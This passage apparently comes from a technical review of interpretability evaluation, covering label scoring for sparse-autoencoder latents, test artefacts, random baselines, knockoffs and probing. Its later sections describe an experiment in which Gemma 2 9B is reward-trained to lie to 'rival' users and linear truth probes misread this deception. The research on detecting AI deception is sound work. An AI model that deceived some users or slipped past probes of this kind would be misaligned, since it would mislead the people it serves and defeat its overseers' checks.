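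Testing with paraphrases also assumes that a latent should track meaning. But a latent for the word "short" should stop firing when a paraphrase uses "brief" instead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some latents may rightly depend on wording. Imitations test such latents more fairly because the language model is prompted to keep whatever the excerpts share, including a particular word.

### Combining the results

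Together with a label score, the two kinds of label-free test can suggest where a fault lies:

| Examples look coherent | Label score | Sensitivity | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | High | Label or scorer |
| Yes | High | Low | Unit, or a condition that everyone overlooked |
| No | Low | Low | Unit, or a pattern that the judges cannot see |
| No | High | High | The coherence test |

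The first row is the clearest. If a language model can write new texts that activate a latent, the examples contain a pattern that a label could describe. Tian and colleagues inspected latents with high sensitivity and low label scores, and most looked interpretable. They attributed the low scores to noise in the automated scoring.

Jedryszek and Crook report a similar case in which the label was wrong. A latent labelled "proline at structural boundaries" passed intruder detection, but it fires on 86.5% of all prolines and has no preference for those at boundaries, so "proline" would have been a better label. They could test the context given in 16 labels, and five of those labels failed, though two of the failures rested on very few activations.

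The main evidence for the second row is the 82 latents with good labels and low sensitivity. If a latent's gap follows a rule, such as "only in code", a narrower label would fit and the latent may be sound.

A latent for zinc-binding sites is close to the last row, although Jedryszek and Crook did not measure its sensitivity. It scored 42% on intruder detection, below their pass mark of 50%. Yet among histidines and cysteines, the amino acids that usually hold zinc, those that activate the latent are about six times as likely as average to be at a known zinc site. The label was right, and they would have discarded a useful latent if they had relied on intruder detection alone.

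### Unspoken labels, filtered latents and unused units

Tests without a written label still depend on finding a pattern. A reader who spots an intruder relies on some pattern in the other passages, and so does a language model that imitates them. That pattern acts as an unwritten label, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a written one. Suppose a latent fires on a word only in formal writing, and the imitations use the word casually. If the annotators also overlook the difference, they will judge the imitations indistinguishable from the real excerpts, and the latent will seem to miss text it should fire on. The blinded check cannot rule this out, because the annotators see the same kind of excerpts as the language model and can miss the same condition. Label-free tests do eliminate errors in wording or applying a label, which caused much of the trouble with the human-written labels.

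The sensitivity results also cover only some of the latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 excerpts, and those that stopped firing on more than a tenth of their own excerpts once the surrounding text was removed. The second filter removed 51% of the latents they examined in dictionaries of 65,000, and 79% in dictionaries of a million. Without it, a latent that needs a longer context would have seemed insensitive only because the excerpts were short. But because of the filter, the 6% figure does not apply to the whole dictionary, and the comparison between widths uses more heavily selected latents in the wider SAEs. Sensitivity still declined with width when they changed the filter's threshold, so the threshold alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

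A coherent and sensitive latent may still have no role in the model's computation. Even random dictionaries can contain latents that look interpretable. Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence of the same problem in trained transcoders. They kept only the most active neurons in a layer, corrected the layer's output with a simple learned adjustment, and compared the result with a transcoder. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately, but the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what the transcoder had learned therefore did not affect the predictions.

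About half of the transcoder activity in later layers came from latents that closely match single neurons. Many of the other latents were interpretable, but these varied more between training runs and matched the layer's computation less well. For example, transcoders had latents for many two-word phrases, while individual neurons almost never singled one out. A phrase latent could easily pass intruder detection and the sensitivity test. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison does not show which latents are unused, and a phrase could still affect the model's computation through a combination of neurons.

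Jedryszek and Crook showed that the zinc latents in the protein model fire at zinc-binding sites. To find out whether the model uses these latents, someone would have to change their activity and see whether the predicted structure changes.

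## Checks on the test itself

A score can change while the unit and the label stay the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote five labels for latent 2208 of an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. It based each label on a different random sample of the passages that activate the latent most. The five labels were nearly identical, yet their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. A researcher who ran the test once could have called the latent a success or a failure, depending on the sample.

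Researchers have checked scoring methods by damaging correct labels, repeating measurements, scoring without the label, and scoring units that ought to do badly.

### Damaging a correct label

Oikarinen and colleagues take units with a known correct label and damage the list of inputs that the label fits. In the *missing labels* test they delete a random half of the list, as if the label were too narrow. In the *extra labels* test they add random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A formula passes if its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests, on real units as well as on simulated ones that match their label perfectly. The table gives the share of real units whose score dropped:

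| Formula | Labels missing | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Recall cannot fall when the list grows, because the list still contains every input on which the unit fires. Precision stays about the same when a random half of the list is removed, because the unit still fires on the same share of what remains. Only five of the 18 formulas pass both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve.

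Most of the other failures happen because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on one input in 1,000 and has a perfect label. Doubling the list of inputs that the label marks as firing adds one silent input per 1,000. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on firing and silent inputs, then drops from 1 to 0.9995, while correlation drops to 0.71 and intersection over union to 0.5.

When detection uses equal numbers of firing and silent passages, it measures balanced accuracy, which is why a label covering every "stop" could score about as well as the exact one. Simulation has the same weakness when half of its passages come from the strongest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang, Geiger and colleagues found low F1 scores among GPT-4's labels with high simulation scores. When a language model writes the matching texts, they cover only a fraction of what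 fits the label, so these tests instead favour labels that are too narrow.

A further check used neurons whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, which each represent one class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of neuron and label, then measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives close to 0. Scoring by correlation reached 0.88, by recall 0.67, and by correlation on the skewed sample 0.66.

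Both tests assume that the unit has a correct label, but that is in dispute for a latent such as 6510, which has a gap at "short".

### Asking people instead

Most studies with human raters show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits, which measures only recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) set out to measure correlation over a whole image collection. Asking three people about every image would have cost about $600 per label. In a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 13% of the answers were also wrong. If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, raters with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

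To reduce the cost, the study mostly showed raters the images that affect the correlation most, which are those that strongly activate the neuron and that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, expects to fit the label. It then reweighted the answers to correct for this selection. The study used Bayes' rule to combine the raters' answers. If a concept has a 1% chance of appearing in an image and raters err 13% of the time, two "yes" answers raise the probability that the concept is present to only 31%. Using SigLIP's estimate instead of the fixed 1% made the results more accurate. With two raters and 90 images per neuron, testing a label cost $0.72.

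They then compared five labelling methods on 200 neurons from two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, which chooses labels that fit a neuron's whole range of activity, did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. The others averaged 0.12 to 0.16, and two recent methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. However, Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP was also part of the evaluation. With the fixed 1%, its lead over the runner-up was 0.02 to 0.03 in each classifier, or about 1.2 standard errors if the errors are independent.

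Even the winner's correlation is low. Poor labels, polysemantic neurons and the raters' mistakes could all contribute, and the study does not separate them.

### Repeating the measurement

To see whether latent 2208 was typical, van der Ben and colleagues tested up to 267 latents at a time in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. They scored every label with Gemini Flash, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity. They varied four choices one at a time: the corpus (four), the random draw of activating passages (five), the explainer model (two) and the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases). For comparison, they also tried three SAE architectures.

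They measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between different latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score when the test is repeated. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. A value below 0.5 counts as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for the same latent vary more than the differences between latents would suggest.

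Across random draws, the intraclass correlation for simulation was −0.02 on Pythia and −0.05 on Apertus. It was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. Under simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, which is 0.4 shared latents out of 239.

The next table divides the variance among the five sources, with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it:

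| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 50% / 47% | 20% / 17% | 11% / 8% | 63% / 62% |
| Corpus | 38% / 39% | 60% / 46% | 48% / 29% | 24% / 23% |
| Explainer | 5% / 5% | 11% / 9% | 11% / 6% | 7% / 9% |
| Wording | 4% / 5% | 8% / 13% | 29% / 57% | 7% / 5% |
| SAE architecture | 2% / 3% | 1% / 15% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |

The shares in each column add up to about 100%, so they leave out the differences between latents. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for a few entries, such as 59% for the draw in simulation on Pythia, but the pattern is the same. Architecture accounts for little of the variance, although papers often use these scores to compare architectures. This does not prove that the architectures are equally good, because latents from different SAEs have no natural one-to-one match and the study could compare only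 the overall distributions of scores.

Some of the corpus effect may be real, since a latent for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text. The effect of wording is harder to justify, because a paraphrase changes neither the latent nor the meaning of the label. The ICC across paraphrases was only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing, compared with 0.82 or more for simulation and detection.

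The effect of the draw may be partly specific to this experiment. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all 239 latents was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each latent's passages had varied independently, the average would have moved by only about 0.02. Something that affected all the latents must have changed between draws, perhaps the passages used for scoring. The prompt printed in the paper also calls for one prediction per text, whereas simulation normally predicts every token, and a correlation based on so few numbers is noisy. The exact shares may therefore not hold for other pipelines. In any case, an easy remedy is to run the test on several draws and report how well the scores agree.

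### Scoring without the label

Repeating a test cannot expose a fault that is present in every run. Fuzzing relies on marked tokens, so the program that builds the test must also mark tokens in passages where the unit is inactive. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that the number of marks can reveal the answer.

Neuronpedia's program marks a firing passage at every token that reaches at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. It gives each silent passage as many marks as the average number of tokens with any activation in the firing passages, rounded up. Weakly active tokens count toward that average but aren't marked in the firing passages, so silent passages in the stored GPT-2 tests have 3.6 marks on average and firing passages have 1.9. Chen's rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly the number of marks that the program gives to silent passages, and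 "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 latents, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the label or the text, while the language models that scored the tests reached 0.838.

Chen gives the rule an advantage by supplying the number of marks that silent passages have. A version that estimates this number from the largest count in each test scored 0.905. In a test on 500 further latents, whose analysis Chen had fixed in advance, it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. The result for Gemma was unclear, with only 27 stored tests. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by running a version of Neuronpedia's code. This code also reproduced the order of the passages in every stored test.

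Other cues come from how programs cut and select passages. Neuronpedia's stored activating passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the activation peaks on the ninth token. Always predicting a peak there gives a simulation score of 0.73. The current version of Delphi, the library used in Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent study, where scores may have hit a ceiling, puts a mark at the same position in every silent passage. A rule based only on that position scores 0.978.

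Chen proposes a condition for a score to count as evidence about a label. Let $s(f, e)$ be the score that scorer $f$ gives label $e$, and let $S_G$ be the best score that any rule in a chosen set $G$ achieves from the construction of the test alone. Let $\tilde{e}$ be a label taken from a different latent. The score counts only if

$$s(f, e) > S_G \quad \text{and} \quad s(f, \tilde{e}) \le S_G$$

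The borrowed label has a role like that of control tasks for probes, which check how well a probe does on arbitrary labels.

Neuronpedia's stored scores fail the first half of this condition, but that does not mean the language models used the marks. Chen rebuilt the tests so that silent and firing passages had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while that of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, fell by only 0.001 from 0.861. Llama was evidently not relying on the marks and most likely used the label. The condition can therefore reject a sound score, so it is more useful for designing new tests than for judging old ones.

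New tests can meet this standard. Chen cut passages at random positions, which brought the position rules' scores close to zero. Chen then had Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, simulate 49 latents. Jev's simulations had an average correlation of 0.331 when it used the real labels and 0.013 when it used borrowed ones.

These cues raise doubts about the level of published scores, but Chen did not show that published orderings are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 latents similarly on stored and on clean passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In published fuzzing scores, a wide Gemma Scope dictionary beat a narrower one by 0.03, and this gap changed by 0.004 when the marks no longer revealed the answer. Neither result shows that the orderings are right. In all 200 trials, the ranking test failed to detect a position cue that Chen had planted in half of the latents, so it could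 easily have missed a problem. The dictionary comparison covers a single pair.

### Latents from an untrained network

A unit can score high on a fair test with a correct label and still reflect nothing the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a further control, they took a trained model and replaced each token's usual input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

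In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The overlap probably occurred because a network with random weights still turns different tokens into different activations. A latent in such a network can respond to the token "dog", so the label "the word 'dog'" would be correct. The noise control removes the link between words and activations, which leaves nothing for a label to describe. Its near-chance score also suggests that the scorer did not rely on marking cues like those Chen describes, because such cues should have raised the control's score too.

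A measure of how closely a latent is tied to one token does separate the models. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's activation, within its strongest passages, that falls on token $t$. The entropy of this distribution is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of a latent's activity across tokens is 0 if the latent fires on only one token, and 3 bits if it divides its activity equally among eight. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random models and did not rise, so their latents stayed simple. Equal scores therefore do not mean that the units are equally good, because a label that covers many different tokens is harder to get right than one that names a single word.

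The overlap does not occur in every model. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

Heap and colleagues mention a possible defence of SAEs. A random network still performs a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and the SAE may describe that computation faithfully. If so, the latents in the random network are good units, but a high score cannot show that a unit reflects training, which is what researchers usually want to know about the trained model.

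### How many planted features an SAE recovers

A more demanding check is to train an SAE on data built from known directions and see whether it finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so the settings matched the data.

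When all the directions were equally common, three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, which keeps the most active latents across a whole batch of inputs, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly. TopK, which applies its limit to each input separately, recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

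In a second experiment, some directions were thousands of times more common than others, as in real dictionaries. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The 7% to 9% figure counts every direction equally, however rare. With the frequencies used here, the most common 7% to 9% of directions account for roughly 50% to 60% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE that finds only the most common directions would therefore miss most directions but a much smaller share of the activity on a typical input. This defense of the SAE does not apply to the first experiment, where every direction mattered equally and TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find them.

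Korznikov and colleagues' test data have one active direction for every five dimensions, which makes them harder in this respect than a language model's activations. A layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so even 200 active features per token would mean one for every 11 or 12. The low recovery rates may therefore not apply to language models, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because the directions in their data occur independently. The experiment does show that reconstruction can be good even when almost all the units are wrong. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

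### Dictionaries that can barely learn

Nobody has such a list for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues restricted what an SAE could learn and checked whether its scores got worse. In the *frozen decoder* version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the *frozen encoder* version, a random direction determined what each latent responded to, and training could adjust only that latent's threshold and decoder.

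To score labels, they asked GPT-4o-mini to label 200 latents from each SAE and then to sort 50 firing passages from 50 silent ones. The label score is the accuracy. BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. The paper summarises the comparison as 0.90 against 0.87. The same SAEs had these results on other tests:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
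|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing with one latent tests how well the most relevant latent predicts a property such as sentiment, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values so that the model should, for example, place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. No single restricted version matches the trained SAE on every test, and the paper's headline figures come from the best version for each one.

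Defenders of SAEs could reply that a soft-frozen decoder is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 along any feature, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. An arbitrary direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of containing a direction with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but 0.6 could still be useful. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which limits that component to about 0.31, the probing score fell only to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. They did not report label scores for that setting.

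A stronger reply is that only the decoder was restricted. Labels describe the encoder's role, and the encoder trained freely in both decoder experiments. Freezing the encoder lowered label scores far more, leaving only about 30% of latents with a score above 0.7. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, that would still be about 22,000 with a fairly good label and a random encoder direction. One possible reason is that a random direction with a high threshold responds only to the few kinds of token whose activations happen to align with it, and those can be easy to describe.

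The claim that the restricted versions match the trained SAEs is also too strong. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used three training runs, which is too few to conclude that the two performed equally in the remaining cases.

A dictionary that has learned nothing can score close to a trained one on the editing test. One restricted SAE for Llama 3 8B collapsed completely, with no explained variance and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same type. Restricted versions that scored near 0.49 in that model therefore did no better on editing than the collapsed SAE. This supports the criticism of the test, but it is poor evidence that random dictionaries work.

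Korznikov and colleagues consider another defence, that latents represent concepts in groups, so each one need not be meaningful alone. They tested this by probing with five latents. Among the BatchTopK SAEs from the table, the trained version scored 0.849 and the best restricted one 0.797. They call gaps of this size marginal, but the trained SAE's margin above chance (0.5) was about a sixth larger. If the defence is right, it also undermines labelling latents one at a time.

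These replies weaken the idea that SAEs learn nothing, but Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on SAEs. The evidence for that criticism is good, because a label score of 0.88 is possible even when no decoder direction can align closely with a feature.

### Knockoffs for spurious latents

The comparisons with random networks and frozen dictionaries concern averages, so they don't show which individual latents to trust. With thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with *knockoffs*, a statistical method that gives every latent an artificial counterpart. The counterpart's activity has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the property.

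Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A classifier received the latents and their knockoffs together and had to predict the sentiment. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gave latent $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight it gave the knockoff, then

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least $t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones won by at least $t$. The method picks the smallest $t$ for which

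$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

and keeps every latent that wins by that much. The aim is that on average no more than 10% of the selected latents are irrelevant. The procedure kept 129 of the 512, so at most 11 latents can have lost by the same margin.

The result does not show that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, although Enkhbayar describes them that way. The method limits false selections but not the number of relevant latents it misses. If several latents carry the same information about sentiment, as split latents may, the classifier can rely on one and ignore the rest. A latent for plural nouns could also be an excellent unit and have no bearing on whether a review is positive. The 10% guarantee is only approximate, because the knockoffs assume that activity follows a bell curve, whereas most latents are at zero most of the time.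 Knockoffs are a good safeguard against over-interpreting a correlation with one task, but they cannot sort a dictionary into real and spurious units.

### What a good score certifies about the unit

Suppose a label correlates highly with a latent's activity on ordinary text, and the result holds over several samples. Suppose also that no rule that exploits the test's construction scores as well, and that a label borrowed from another latent scores near zero. Then the label predicts when the latent fires, and the latent must have a describable pattern.

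The certificate covers only the encoder, so it does not support a claim that the decoder's direction is one of the model's own features. It also cannot show that the model learned the pattern, because SAEs on random networks produce latents with good labels too.

To support a stronger claim, an SAE must score higher than the right baseline on the same test. If the claim is about what the model learned, the baseline is an SAE trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the claim is that SAE training found meaningful firing patterns, the baseline is an SAE with a frozen encoder. If the claim is about directions, the baseline is an SAE with a frozen decoder, and the test must depend on the decoder. These comparisons apply to the dictionary as a whole, not to individual latents. If trained latents average 0.90 and latents from a frozen baseline average 0.88, a particular latent that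 scores 0.90 could easily have come from either.

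## Evidence from probes

A probe's label is chosen before training, whereas an SAE latent is labeled afterward. A researcher collects examples, marks which of them have a property, and trains a classifier on the network's activations to distinguish the two groups. In a linear probe, the unit is the direction $w$ found by training, and the probe's score for an activation vector $x$ is $w \cdot x + b$. A concept activation vector is a probe of this kind, mostly used on image networks.

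On data like the training examples, a good probe fits its label by construction, so doubts arise when it fails on new data. Suppose a probe separates true from false statements about cities, but cannot separate a model's true and false statements when the model plays a role. There are four possible explanations:

- Confounding: the marked examples also fit another property, and the probe tracks that one. The direction may be a sound unit, but its label is wrong.
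- Several directions: the network stores the property along different directions in different settings, so no one of them is the right unit.
- Absence: the network does not represent the property in the new setting.
- Memorisation: the probe learned the task itself, for example by memorising an answer for each word, so its good score said little about the network.

Each pair calls for a different observation:

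| Pair | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| Confounding or several directions | Train one linear probe on both settings, with examples on which the two properties disagree. It should succeed if confounding was the problem, and fail if only separate probes can work. |
| Confounding or absence | Train a new probe on marked examples from the new setting. It can succeed only if the information is there. |
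| Confounding or memorisation | Test the probe on unseen items from the old setting. A confounded probe still does well, and a memorising one does not. |
| Several directions or absence | Train a separate probe in each setting. If all succeed on unseen items, the property is present in each. |
| Several directions or memorisation | Test each separate probe on unseen items from its own setting. Only a memorising probe fails. |
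| Absence or memorisation | If the old probe handles unseen items from the old setting, but every probe trained in the new setting fails, the property is probably absent there. |

Showing that a network does not represent a property is hardest, because a probe can also fail if it was applied to the wrong layer or word, or if the network stores the property in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

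### Control tasks

Memorisation was an early worry. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time that gives each word a vector based on its context. For comparison, they built a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "dog" gets the tag for adverbs, every "dog" counts as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

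| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the large neural network probe can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

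Selectivity also depends on the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no trained parameters can solve the control task by returning the tag each word had in the training set. A probe therefore does better on the task when word identity is easy to read from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by replacing the trained model with a random one, which substantially lowered accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

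Control tasks are still a standard check, but they cannot detect confounding. If two properties coincide on every training example, a probe has the same accuracy and selectivity for both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the network really encodes the property.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

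Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which two properties coincide exactly. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then says they are the model's ally or rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with one letter. The letters change on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by reading which letter comes next.

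For a secret bit of 1 and that code, the labels are:

| Label | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer: the bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for the prescribed answer | K | L |

Jayabahu trained linear probes on the activations just before the model answers. On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer always have the same label, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on those trials have identical training data and come out identical. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. More ally trials would not help distinguish the two, because the labels would match on those as well.

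On rival trials the labels are opposites, which fixes how the probe's scores against them are related. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as one half. Guessing gives 0.5. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the probe's scores on random rival trials whose secret bit is 1 and 0. If truth is the label, the trials with bit 1 are the positive examples:

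$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

If the prescribed answer is the label, the trials with bit 0 are the positive ones:

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

Together these cover every case, so $A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$. A probe that scores 0.1 as a detector of truth therefore scores 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. This holds for any model and any layer. Jayabahu's measurements agree with it to within rounding error, but this only confirms that the code works.

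### What the probes scored

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 over three training runs. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so missing information cannot explain the 0.006. Someone who trusted the first probe's label would instead conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

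The comparison separated the labels but also halved the number of training trials, from about 700 for the mixed probe to about 350 for the ally probe. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Another 350 ally trials could have changed the direction the probe learned, but they could not have shown which label fit that direction. Training a mixed probe on 175 trials of each kind would show how much separating the labels helped.

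A score of 0.006 is already some evidence that the information is present, since reversing the probe's sign would give 0.994. But the mixed probe does more than reverse the ally probe. It has to rank both ally and rival trials correctly with the same sign, and its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.59 with the ally probe's at the last layer of four reward-trained models. The mixed probe probably succeeds on both kinds of trial at once, but this is undocumented because Jayabahu did not keep its scores on unseen ally trials.

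The ally probe does not always follow the prescribed answer. In the models where it ended up reversed, it ranked rival trials perfectly by the truth in the middle layers. In one of the Gemma runs, its score had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 and to 0.008 by layer 27. The training labels were the same at every layer, so they did not determine which property the probe tracked. Two other models never learned the game properly and gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The ally probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 at their last layers, possibly because these models never computed the opposite of the bit, which left the probe little to track except the truth.

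Even "prescribed answer" may be the wrong label for what the reversed probe tracks. If the model never makes a mistake, the prescribed answer is also the answer it gives, so the probe could be tracking either. Only a comparison on trials where the model breaks the rules could show which, and Jayabahu does not report one.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often train a new probe for each model or prompt and compare the scores. Jayabahu tested this practice on Llama 3.1 8B, using 15 differently worded system prompts on how to treat rivals and leaving the model's weights unchanged. Probes trained separately on each prompt's ally trials had AUROCs for truth on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation. But a single probe, trained on one reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14.

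For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every unseen ally trial correctly, so the usual check on held-out data gave no reason to prefer one over the other. The model's behaviour also did not explain why the refitted scores varied between prompts. Two prompts led it to lie to rivals equally often (80% of the time), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 for one and 0.080 for the other.

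A frozen probe is not always the better choice, because it can miss a property that a refitted probe finds. Jayabahu also built a version of the task in which the model has to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes trained on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while probes trained on the new version reached 1.000. A change in a refitted probe's score may come from the network or from the fitted direction. A frozen probe's score changes only if the network's activations differ, but the property may simply have moved to another direction. Reporting both scores therefore gives readers more information than reporting either alone.

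### Readable is not the same as used

The argument about labels is a proof that applies wherever two properties coincide in the training data. It does not show that other published failures of lie detectors have this cause, and Jayabahu does not claim that they do. The remedy also requires marked examples of lies, which may not be available for a model that has not yet been caught lying.

It is also unclear whether the mixed probe detects anything more than a leftover copy of the system prompt, which contains the bit. Plain copying is less likely in the version where the model has to infer the bit. In that version, the mixed probe for one Gemma model stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But no model that had to infer the bit lied to rivals reliably, so this version does not fully reproduce the main result.

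To test whether the model uses the direction, Jayabahu added multiples of it to the activations on rival trials. In the Gemma model that always lied, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical length of an activation vector. In a model that had only instructions to lie, adding the mixed direction moved the share of truthful answers (on trials where the bit was 1) between 37% and 52%. Adding the ally direction, which detected truth less well, moved it between 16% and 93%. This larger effect does not prove that the model uses the ally direction to represent truth, because adding the same vector on every trial could simply bias the model towards answering "1".

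### What "truth" probes have picked up

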